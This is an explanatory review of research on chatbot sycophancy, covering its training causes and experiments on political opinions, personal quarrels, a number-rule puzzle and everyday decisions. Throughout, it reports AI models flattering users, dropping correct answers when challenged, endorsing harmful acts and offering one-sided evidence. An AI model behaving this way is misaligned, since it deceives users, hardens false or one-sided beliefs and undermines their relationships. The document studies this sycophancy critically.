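# Whether chatbots that agree with their users harden opinions across a society

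## What sycophancy and belief entrenchment are, and how one could lead to the other

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next words. Developers then train the models further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use chatbots to draft emails, look up symptoms and think through family arguments. Researchers noticed early on that the models tend to side with the user, a tendency they call sycophancy. A single flattering reply matters little, but more than a billion people now use these systems, and some researchers worry that so much agreement could harden opinions across a society or push its opposing groups further apart.

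Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or take the side of its user beyond what the evidence warrants. Agreeing with a user who says the Earth is round is therefore not sycophancy. Validation is broader and covers any reply that tells users their belief, action or feeling is right, whether or not that is warranted. Entrenchment, which might follow, is when a user's belief becomes harder to change because they grow more certain of it or less willing to reconsider it.

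### Three ways of agreeing too much

The plainest form of sycophancy is agreeing with an opinion the user has stated. Suppose a landlord tells a chatbot that rent control ruins cities and asks whether economists think so too. The chatbot warmly agrees and cites some supporting studies. A tenant organiser who praises rent control and asks the same question gets equally warm agreement, with different studies. In a well-known test of this behaviour by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs, poses an argument, and asks which of two stances the model supports. A model that ignored the user's views would take the user's side about half the time. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three small open models through the test, and the finished versions took the user's side in 92% to 94% of the replies that took a side.

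Models also give way when a user contradicts them. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that an adult has 206 bones, then apologise and offer 208 when the user types "Are you sure?" SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues, measures this with questions in mathematics and medicine, followed by rebuttals that escalate from a bare denial to a scholarly-looking citation. Iyer (2025) notes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer.

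The bones and rent control examples look alike, but they may have different causes inside the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied factual questions that a model answered correctly until the user responded. When the user named a preferred answer, a small set of attention heads (components that copy information from one part of a text to another) carried that opinion forward and shifted the model's answer toward it. A bare "Are you sure?" worked through a different set of heads, which suppressed the original answer. A fix for one form of sycophancy could therefore leave the other in place.

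The remaining form concerns the user's conduct or self-image. A man writes that he walked out of his sister's wedding because she had seated him beside an ex, and asks whether he overreacted. The chatbot tells him that he protected his peace and that his feelings are completely valid. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this social sycophancy. It can contradict the user's stated opinion: a person who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be told that they did what was right for them. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted the poster in the wrong, and on average the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

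Some researchers use "sycophancy" only for agreement with factual errors. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define a model's sycophancy as the average rate at which its replies endorse a false belief conveyed in the prompt. This measure is clear, but it doesn't help much with politics, because most questions that divide a society, such as whether immigration should fall, have no provably correct answer. On such questions, researchers have to compare the replies that people with opposing views receive.

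### Why models do it

Sycophancy is usually explained as a result of training chatbots on human ratings. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second program (the reward model) to predict which reply people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one, and that reward models trained on human preferences often score the sycophantic reply higher.

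Shapira and colleagues modeled how a chatbot's mild tendency to agree can grow in training. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time, and endorsing replies get one point more reward than correcting ones. With β at 1, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of e, from 0.43 to 1.16, which puts the new rate at about 54%. The same training would raise a chatbot that started at 1% to less than 3%. The effect of ratings that favor agreement therefore depends on how unsure the chatbot was to begin with.

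Yang and colleagues doubt that preference ratings cause most sycophancy. Before preference training, a model learns from raw text in pre-training and then learns to imitate example conversations in supervised fine-tuning. The team tested three model families whose makers publish a saved copy after each stage, checking every copy for all three forms of sycophancy. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many training examples as preference training.

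This is the most direct evidence so far on where sycophancy comes from, though the models are far smaller than those that run ChatGPT. Ratings may also affect a model indirectly. Developers generate much of their fine-tuning data with large commercial models that have already had preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, showed that preference training can pass sycophancy from the models that write the training examples to the model that learns from them, even when the examples look neutral. Fine-tuning and preference training probably both contribute. Sycophancy is also hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that a correction to reward models could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without reducing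 agreement with their right ones or causing other problems.

### What "hardening" can mean

If sycophantic replies change people, they could change at least four things, which are easy to confuse. Attitude extremity is how far an opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale. Certainty is how sure the person feels. Willingness to reconsider is whether they would still listen to a case against their view. The distance between camps, which researchers call ideological polarization, is the gap between the average opinions of opposing groups.

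Imagine four residents of a town, two from each of its two parties, who rate a plan to charge cars for entering the centre on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). In each party, one resident answers 30 and the other 70. All four rate their certainty at 6 out of 10 and would read an article by the other side. The table starts from this case and changes one thing at a time.

| What happens | Average distance from midpoint | Certainty | Would read the other side | Gap between the parties |
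|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Everyone grows surer | 20 | 8 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Two people stop listening | 20 | 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Everyone moves 10 points outward | 30 | 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| One person in each party switches sides | 20 | 6 | 4 of 4 | 40 |

In the last row, the two switchers change their opinions to match their parties'. Nobody has become more extreme, but parties that agreed on average are now 40 points apart. In the row above, whether the camps have moved apart depends on how one defines them. The gap between the parties stays at zero, but the gap between supporters and opponents of the charge grows from 40 points to 60.

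Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) use that second kind of camp in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, defining polarization as the difference in average choices between people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other. In their experiment, people who had talked to a chatbot felt surer of their decisions, but the gap between the two camps shrank. A study that reported only certainty would have missed the smaller gap and made the chatbot look worse.

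Polarization of opinions is distinct from affective polarization, which is dislike of and hostility toward the opposing camp. Affective polarization can rise while opinions stay the same: the four residents could keep all their numbers and still stop speaking to neighbours from the other party. A chatbot could conceivably increase one kind without the other, for example by assuring a user that her brother-in-law is impossible to reason with while offering no view on the charge. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, scores users' political messages for both kinds, measuring how far the stated position lies from the centre and how heated the language is, from calm to hostile.

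Because studies use different scales, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a group's answers are. When the answers form a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If answers about the charge have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 2 points, which would move someone from the middle of the town's ranking to above 54% of the others. In a like-minded group with an SD of 10, the same 2 points would count as 0.2 SD, so a shift can look twice as big in a narrow sample.

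### From single users to a society

Aggregation is the step from effects on single users to a change in the opinions of a population. For sycophancy to harden or divide a society, all of the following have to be true:

1. The chatbots people actually use validate opinions on contested public questions. A laboratory version with instructions to flatter does not settle this.
2. The validation changes beliefs compared with what the same people would otherwise have read or heard.
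3. The change lasts, or later conversations add to it.
4. Enough people have such conversations about the same questions.
5. Nothing else offsets the effect, such as new facts in the chatbot's own replies, or friends and events that pull the other way.

A chatbot's effect on opinions depends on what its users would otherwise have heard. Zu suggests that chatbots take over requests that might have gone to search engines, official websites, human helpers, or nowhere at all. A chatbot that replaces a partisan friend could flatter its user and still leave them less partisan than the friend would have. If the user would otherwise have asked no one, there is no other influence to compare it with, and its effect is simply the change it makes to the user's views.

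How far validating chats push two camps apart depends heavily on how long their effect lasts. Suppose supporters of the charge average 70 on a 100-point scale and opponents average 30. Each month, one person in ten in each camp has a validating chat about the charge and moves 2 points further from the other camp. Each camp's average then moves by 0.2 points, so the gap widens by 0.4 points, too little for an opinion poll to detect. If the effect fades within the month, the gap stays about 0.4 points wider however many years the chats continue. If the effect doesn't fade and each month adds another 0.4 points, the gap grows by 4.8 points in a year, which would be politically significant.

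Validation deepens a society's divisions only when it hardens views on questions people share, so a great deal of it might have no such effect. If a million people each asked a chatbot about a private quarrel, such as who should have done the dishes or whether a friend deserved a text message, they might all come away surer of being right, as people did in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. But because the quarrels are unrelated, the million people would not sort into two camps, and no poll question would detect the change. One test of social sycophancy checks for this pattern within a single dispute. It gives a model the dispute twice, told once from each party's side, and counts the model as sycophantic if it clears both. Validating both sides in this way may well wreck a friendship or a marriage, even if it does not add to the divisions in society.

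Some private quarrels, however, follow wider social divisions. If chatbots regularly told wives that husbands are the problem and husbands that wives are, the answers would contribute to a division between men and women. People who get used to being told they are right in private disputes may also lose patience with disagreement in general, but this is a conjecture that a study of private disputes alone cannot test.

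### How many people, and what they talk about

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. CTV News reported that its maker, OpenAI, has since announced more than 1 billion active users, and in December the Chinese outlet DoNews, citing Bloomberg, gave a weekly figure above 1.2 billion. Users also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

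Zu ran classifiers over 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in only 3.9% of them, even under a broad definition that includes help with a benefits form or a court ruling. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or explanation and 9.4% voiced an opinion or argued. In the largest collection, which holds chats with public ChatGPT services, 3.3% of conversations were political, and users stated their own position in 8.2% of those. So about 27 in 10,000 conversations in that collection contain a political opinion for the chatbot to agree with.

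That figure is rough, and probably low. The collections are not a sample of all users, and in one made up of chats people chose to share by link, the political share was 18.7%. A question can also imply an opinion without stating it. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change, which might be mistaken for a request for information. Still, the order of magnitude is useful. Zu cites OpenAI's count of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. If 27 in 10,000 of those held a political opinion, that makes about 49 million messages a week, or one per user every fourteen weeks. This estimate is loose because the share refers to conversations, not messages. A minority of keen users must send most of them.

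A small but growing share of people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10% do so each week, up from 7%, according to a University of Oxford summary. The Decoder reports that the figure is 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds, though only 1% of all respondents call chatbots their main source of news.

Personal use makes up much more of the traffic. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, it accounts for between 55% and 64% of conversations, and health and wellness is the leading personal topic in every country. "Personal" means anything outside work and coursework, including translation and creative writing, so only some of these conversations are requests for advice about the user's own life. Still, nearly half of respondents under 30 in a survey cited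 by Cheng and colleagues had asked an AI for relationship advice.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, looked for sycophancy in chats that sought personal guidance, drawn from a million chats in March and April 2026. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these chats overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship advice fits the idea that these chats concern unrelated quarrels, but spirituality fits it less well, because faith is a private matter that has also long divided societies.

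## Experiments comparing agreeable chatbots with critical ones

To test whether sycophantic replies change people's minds, psychologists randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot told to agree with them or to one told to push back. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference between them afterwards should come from the conversations. In experiments on divisive political issues, quarrels between friends and relatives, and a puzzle about numbers, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot came away surer of themselves than people who talked to the critical one.

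### Opinions on guns, abortion and immigration

The main work on political opinions is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, on gun control, 1,083 Americans chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four groups. One talked to a chatbot instructed to validate the person's perspective, and another to a chatbot instructed to question it and offer alternatives. A third group used GPT-4o with no added instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat. The team then repeated the experiment on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare,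 with 1,019 people and the newer GPT-5.

Iyer reports that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The critical chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to people who chatted about pets. This comparison is sounder than measuring the change from before to after, because people who answer the same question twice often drift a little, usually toward the middle if they started near an extreme, and the pet group should drift as much as the others.

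If the answers run from 0 to 100, a shift of 2.68 points would take someone from 70 to just under 73. That is small, though it came from one short conversation. Ratings made after a single chat can't show whether the shift lasted a week.

Rathje and colleagues also found that talking to the agreeable chatbot made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result looks less secure than the one on opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with an agreeable chatbot rated themselves against the average person much as those with a neutral one did. The two studies used different topics and comparisons, so both results could be right. But if each flattering chat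 raised people's self-regard further, the effect should have appeared in the longer study.

### One-sided facts and praise

An agreeable chatbot usually both tells users that they are right and gives them facts that support their side. The remaining experiment by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, separated the two. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated the user's view. Likewise, some of the critical chatbots argued back with facts, while others simply disagreed. To an opponent of gun control, for instance, one agreeable chatbot might describe a heavily armed region with little crime, and another might say only that the view was sensible.

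When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the critical one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, Iyer reports, the two groups did not differ. Validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversations. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided choice of facts moves opinions.

This may be the paper's most useful finding, because it means that a developer who removed the compliments but kept the selective evidence would have a duller chatbot that hardened opinions just as much. It also makes the effect look more like ordinary persuasion toward the side the user already favors than something peculiar to flattery. The result does not prove that validation alone does nothing, though, because each of the five groups had only about 240 people, too few to rule out a small difference.

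### Why confirming examples mislead

A chatbot can also mislead people without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule they follow. Most people guess something narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and then test only triples that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. In Wason's version the rule was that the numbers increase, so these tests always seemed to confirm the guess.

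Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers are even" and had 557 people play three rounds with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1. In each round the player saw a triple, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. The chatbot supplied the later triples, and its instructions differed across five groups of players.

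| Chatbot's instructions | Possible next triple after the guess "goes up by two" | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take triples from a random list of even numbers | 14-2-8 | 29.5% |
| Show triples that break the player's guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Praise the player's thinking, with no instructions about triples | Chatbot's own choice | 11.8% |
| Show triples that fit the player's guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
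| Run the game, with no further instructions | Chatbot's own choice | 5.9% |

To see why confirming triples mislead, suppose the numbers run only from 2 to 20. Eight triples of even numbers go up by two, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The true rule, any three even numbers, allows 1,000 triples, because each place can hold any of ten numbers. A player who has guessed "even numbers going up by two" learns nothing from seeing 8-10-12 if the chatbot picks triples to fit the guess, since it could show that triple under either rule. But a player who doesn't know this may take 8-10-12 for a random draw from the triples the rule allows. Such a draw has a 1 in 8 chance under the player's rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true one, so it appears to multiply the odds of the player's guess against the true rule by 125. Another such triple multiplies them by 125 again, even though the player's only mistake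 is the assumption about how the examples were chosen.

Only 8 in 1,000 random triples go up by two, so the first one almost always disproves the player's guess. The player then has to think of a broader rule, and some think of "even numbers". This is why random triples produced five times the discovery rate of the chatbot with no further instructions. They also did better than triples chosen to break the guess, probably because a triple such as 2-8-14 still rises in equal steps and can lead the player to another guess that is too narrow. A triple such as 14-2-8 rules out several patterns at once.

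Players' confidence changed even more than their success at finding the rule. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points among players who saw confirming triples and by 5.4 points among those with the uninstructed chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points among players whose triples did not fit their guess and by 56.8 points among those who got random triples, most of whom still failed to find the rule but knew they had failed.

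The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Batista and Griffiths had planned to compare players shown confirming triples with players shown triples that broke their guess, and the difference in discovery between those two groups could easily be due to chance. The fivefold gap between the random group and the uninstructed chatbot's group comes from an exploratory comparison. More players also dropped out of the random group, where about 16% never gave a final rating. If all of them had failed to find the rule, the group's discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still four times the rate with the uninstructed chatbot.

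Praise seems to have made little difference. Players whose chatbot praised them found the rule more often (11.8%) than players whose chatbot had no such instructions (5.9%), but the gap is too small to support a conclusion. As in the political experiment, the harm came from the choice of evidence. Immigration policy differs from a number puzzle because people bring years of experience to a political question and hear the other side's examples whether they want to or not. Batista and Griffiths allow that firm prior beliefs might be harder to shift, but also that the effect could be stronger on social and political topics, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense there.

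### Quarrels with friends and family

A private quarrel has no hidden rule to discover, so Cheng and colleagues used other people's judgment as the standard. In a paper that *Science* published in March 2026, they tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts, which included posts from a Reddit forum, general requests for advice, and statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature.

The study's headline figure, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understandably but wrongly reported it as "49 percent more likely". On the general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points, which makes the models more than twice as likely to endorse. On the Reddit posts, the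 human rate was zero because the team had picked only posts that the forum condemned, so the models' 51% is also the gap. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the two gaps can only be averaged as points.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human answer explained that visitors are expected to take their trash home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

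These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. On the statements about harmful acts, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side, but a typical model took a side on just 1,432 of 6,560 statements. It therefore endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten, which is still bad but much less alarming than 47%.

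The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. (The 2025 preprint had 1,604 because it lacked the experiment on whether the reply came from a human or an AI.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise mend things. The table gives the average rating after an agreeable reply minus the average after a disapproving one.

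| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to mend things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply presented as human or as AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chats are the better guide to real life, and their effects are a third to a half as large as the largest ones in the table. People who remember a quarrel can weigh the chatbot's opinion against what they know about it. Still, a rise of a full point on a 7-point scale, from about 4.2 to 5.2, is a lot for one conversation. Willingness to mend things changed less, falling from about 4.9 to 4.4.

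Participants in the study also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. The reply had the same effect on people's judgments whether its style was warm or machine-like, and whether or not they believed an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This resembles the results with political facts and number triples, where the damage came from what the chatbot left out.

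The ratings are harder to interpret for the live chats than for the imagined disputes. The forum's voters had already condemned the person in every imagined dispute, so a reader who felt less in the right had moved toward the voters' verdict. Nobody had judged the real quarrels discussed in the live chats, and some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. The disapproving chatbot criticized them anyway, and if one of them then offered to apologize, that counted as an improvement.

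### Which chatbot people like and trust

In the political experiments, participants consistently enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more, chose them over the critical ones, and saw them as unbiased while seeing the critical ones as highly biased. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported somewhat more trust in the chatbot, and were about 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Participants often mistook agreement for objectivity, calling the agreeable chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment with human and AI labels, the effect of agreeable replies was stronger in people who thought the adviser was objective.

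Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

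In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that opened with a balanced view. The chatbot then either moved toward the participant's opinion or stayed balanced, and it either paid compliments or kept to plain information. When it paid compliments, participants found it less authentic and trusted it less if it moved toward their opinion than if it stayed balanced. The reverse was true when it kept to plain information.

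Participants could apparently tell when a chatbot was trying too hard, but they didn't notice when it changed its position in a neutral voice. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same effect, since agreement raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply had a warm, human-like style. Sun and Wang's result needs repeating because they tested only four groups of about 56 people on a single topic. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that they call for work on more divisive subjects. They also measured trust in the chatbot, not whether anyone's opinion of self-driving cars changed. If the pattern holds for politics, the most influential sycophantic chatbot would be one with a neutral, factual tone, and its users would be the least likely to notice the sycophancy.

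These preferences bear on how much validation people will get from chatbots outside the laboratory. Making a chatbot more critical seems to take little effort. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team got more critical answers by telling a model to start its output with "wait a minute". But developers who watch ratings and return visits have a commercial reason not to make this change, and users who can choose between styles will often pick the one that agrees with them.

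### Which chatbot moved people

If people are more certain of their opinions after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a critical one, either chatbot could have caused the difference. Suppose people rate their certainty at 7 after an agreeable chat and at 5 after a critical one. If they would have said 5 with no chat at all, the agreeable chatbot made them more certain. If they would have said 7, the agreeable chatbot had no effect and the critical one made them less certain. The 2-point difference is the same in both cases, but only the first supports the concern that agreeable chatbots harden opinions.

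The political experiments can separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism because some participants chatted about pets instead. If the rise of 2.68 points was also measured against that group, as the design suggests, agreement accounts for a little over half of the gap between the agreeable and critical chatbots, and criticism for the rest. In the number game, players rated their confidence before and after. It rose by 9.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 56.8 with random ones, so agreement accounts for only about a seventh of the gap.

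Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels had no neutral chatbot for comparison. When they write that sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to make amends, they mean that it was lower than after a disapproving reply. They explain that neutral replies made a poor baseline because readers often took them as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in a separate 1,099-person study of conflicts. After one conversation, people with the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This study asked different questions, so it isn't a failed replication of Cheng and colleagues' work. But it raises the possibility that much of the gap they found came from the disapproving replies, which may have talked people into apologizing.

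The agreeable chatbot still had some effects compared with a neutral one. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 592 people, those who discussed a personal problem with the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough (by 0.26 SD). They also expected to need more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative (by 0.18 SD). These effects are modest, but they concern conversations with people who might otherwise have told users they were wrong.

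Most of the agreeable chatbots in these experiments were instructed to agree, so their effects don't show whether ordinary chatbots do harm. When Rathje and colleagues tested GPT-4o without instructions, it did not significantly raise extremity on political questions. In the number game, however, GPT-5.1 without instructions raised confidence about as much as the chatbot that confirmed every guess. The agreeable chatbot in the live quarrels had instructions, but it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Ordinary chatbots also change with each release, so a result for GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

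Without an agreeable chatbot, few people would take their question to one built to contradict them, and many would ask no one. To compare a chatbot's effect with that of asking no one, an experiment needs a control group that never discusses the question with a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included such a group.

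## Experiments comparing ordinary chatbots with no chatbot

The comparison that bears most directly on society is between people who talk to a default chatbot, which has no added instruction to agree or disagree, and a no-chat control group, which answers the same questions without talking to a chatbot about them. Few experiments include both groups. In the broadest one that does, by Conlon and Schwardmann, a fairly sycophantic default chatbot brought people's decisions closer together.

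### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions, chosen at random from thirty. Some had right answers, such as working out a tax bill from a table of rates. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, or whether higher incomes are worth 10% inflation. Most of the choices involved real money. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier paper by Enke and colleagues, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

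Participants read about a decision and then said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In a third of the decisions, chosen at random, they went straight to their final choice. In another third, they first talked to a default-style chatbot, whose instructions asked only for a friendly conversation and short replies. In the rest, the chatbot's instructions also included the line "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. The chats lasted three minutes on average and opened with a stock message to the chatbot stating which way the person leaned.

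The default-style chatbot was sycophantic even without the extra line. The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as the risk of a stock fund or the boredom of counting. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, record which ones the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 chats. Human assistants who checked a sample agreed with Claude 79% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. In the average default-style chat, 62% of the considerations favored the user's leaning. The extra line raised that to 77%.

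### Measuring the gap

One task was to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund for a year. Suppose that, without a chat, people who first leaned toward the fund put an average of $650 into it, and people who first leaned toward savings put an average of $350 into the fund. Conlon and Schwardmann call the difference between the two averages, here $300, polarization. To compare results across tasks that use dollars, tax estimates or ratings, they divide polarization by the standard deviation (SD) of choices in the no-chat group. If that is also $300, polarization is 1 SD, close to the average of 1.03 SD across the thirty tasks. The table applies the experiment's average effects to these invented figures.

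| Before the final choice | Leaned toward the fund | Leaned toward savings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $650 | $350 | $300 |
| Default-style chat | $616 | $381 | $235 |
| More sycophantic chat | $646 | $356 | $290 |

The default-style chat narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD, about a fifth of its size, with both camps moving toward the middle. The more sycophantic chat narrowed it by 0.03 SD, which could easily be chance. So sycophancy left people further apart than the default-style chat did, but only by canceling the narrowing that a chat would otherwise have produced.

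The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened noticeably in only one, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could be due to chance.

Three of the tasks exaggerate the average narrowing, however, because they offered only two choices, such as whether or not to cooperate with a stranger. A person who leans toward cooperating can only move toward not cooperating, so anything that unsettles people, including confusion, narrows the gap between the two groups. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' certainty that one of the two options was right, the average narrowing fell from 0.21 SD to 0.13 SD. The smaller figure is safer and still clearly above zero.

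### Closer together and surer

After each choice, participants rated how certain they were that their best decision was close to the one they had made. Default-style chats raised this certainty by 0.14 SD in tasks with right answers and by 0.12 SD in the others. The cautious investor in the example might go from $350 to $381 and feel surer about $381 than they would have felt about $350.

In the tasks with right answers, people had some reason to feel surer, because the default-style chats also reduced their errors by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more than the default-style chats did, by 0.17 SD in those tasks and 0.19 SD in the others. It probably reduced errors by less, at 0.04 or 0.10 SD depending on the analysis.

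The researchers also asked people how sure they were about which side of a fixed line the right answer lay on. In the task about sending money to a stranger, for instance, they asked how sure people were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. The more sycophantic chat left the two camps 0.12 SD further apart on this question than no chat did. People made much the same choices as they would have without the chat, but were more convinced that their side was right, a form of entrenchment that can't be detected by measuring choices alone. The default-style chat had no such effect.

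### Why a sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap

Two participants played a game in which three strangers each hold $3 and decide how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by a fifth and the players split it equally, so each dollar returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it, though the group gains. Both participants leaned toward giving little. The default-style chatbot told one that holding back was tempting but that if everyone did so, they would all end up with less. It suggested giving 40% to 50%, and the participant gave $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other that past experience was a valuable guide and that it was important to do what felt right, and that participant gave nothing.

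The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they are weak evidence, but they fit the explanation that Conlon and Schwardmann favor. If 62% of a chatbot's points support the user, 38% do not, and the user is more likely to have overlooked those. An unfamiliar objection may change a decision more than another reason to do what the user already had in mind. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that a little validation might make people more willing to listen, or that users may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise. Their data support the explanation about new information better than either of these suggestions.

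The fall in errors supports this. The share of arguments that favored the user also predicted a chat's effect on the gap better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that one-sided facts, not praise, make political opinions more extreme. Across tasks, each additional 10 percentage points of arguments favoring the user went with about 0.11 SD less narrowing. If that trend is linear, a rough extrapolation suggests that a chatbot would start to push the camps apart once about four fifths of its arguments favored the user.

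Other explanations fit the data less well:

- *Flattery backfires.* If obvious flattery made people suspicious of their own leaning, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, and it narrowed it less.
- *People simply had longer to think.* The two kinds of chat took the same time, about three minutes, and only one narrowed the gap clearly.
- *Chats add random error.* This probably explains part of the effect in the two-option tasks, but random error would not have made people more accurate.
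- *The default-style chatbot seemed critical next to the flattering one.* The effect should then have grown as people met both kinds, and the researchers found no clear trend over the ten tasks.

The accuracy gains seem to conflict with the results of Batista and Griffiths's number game, where players with an uninstructed chatbot rarely found the rule, but the tasks differ. Someone working out a tax bill may not know the method, and even an agreeable chatbot can explain it. Players in the number game needed examples that contradicted their guess. The game also had no group that played alone, so it shows that the chatbot did worse than random examples but can't show whether it did worse than no help.

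Most specialists did not expect the gap to narrow. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% said a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the gap would narrow and that sycophancy would work against the narrowing. The survey has no bearing on whether the result is right, but it is evidence against the complaint that the researchers chose tasks in which nobody would have expected harm.

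### How typical the chatbot was

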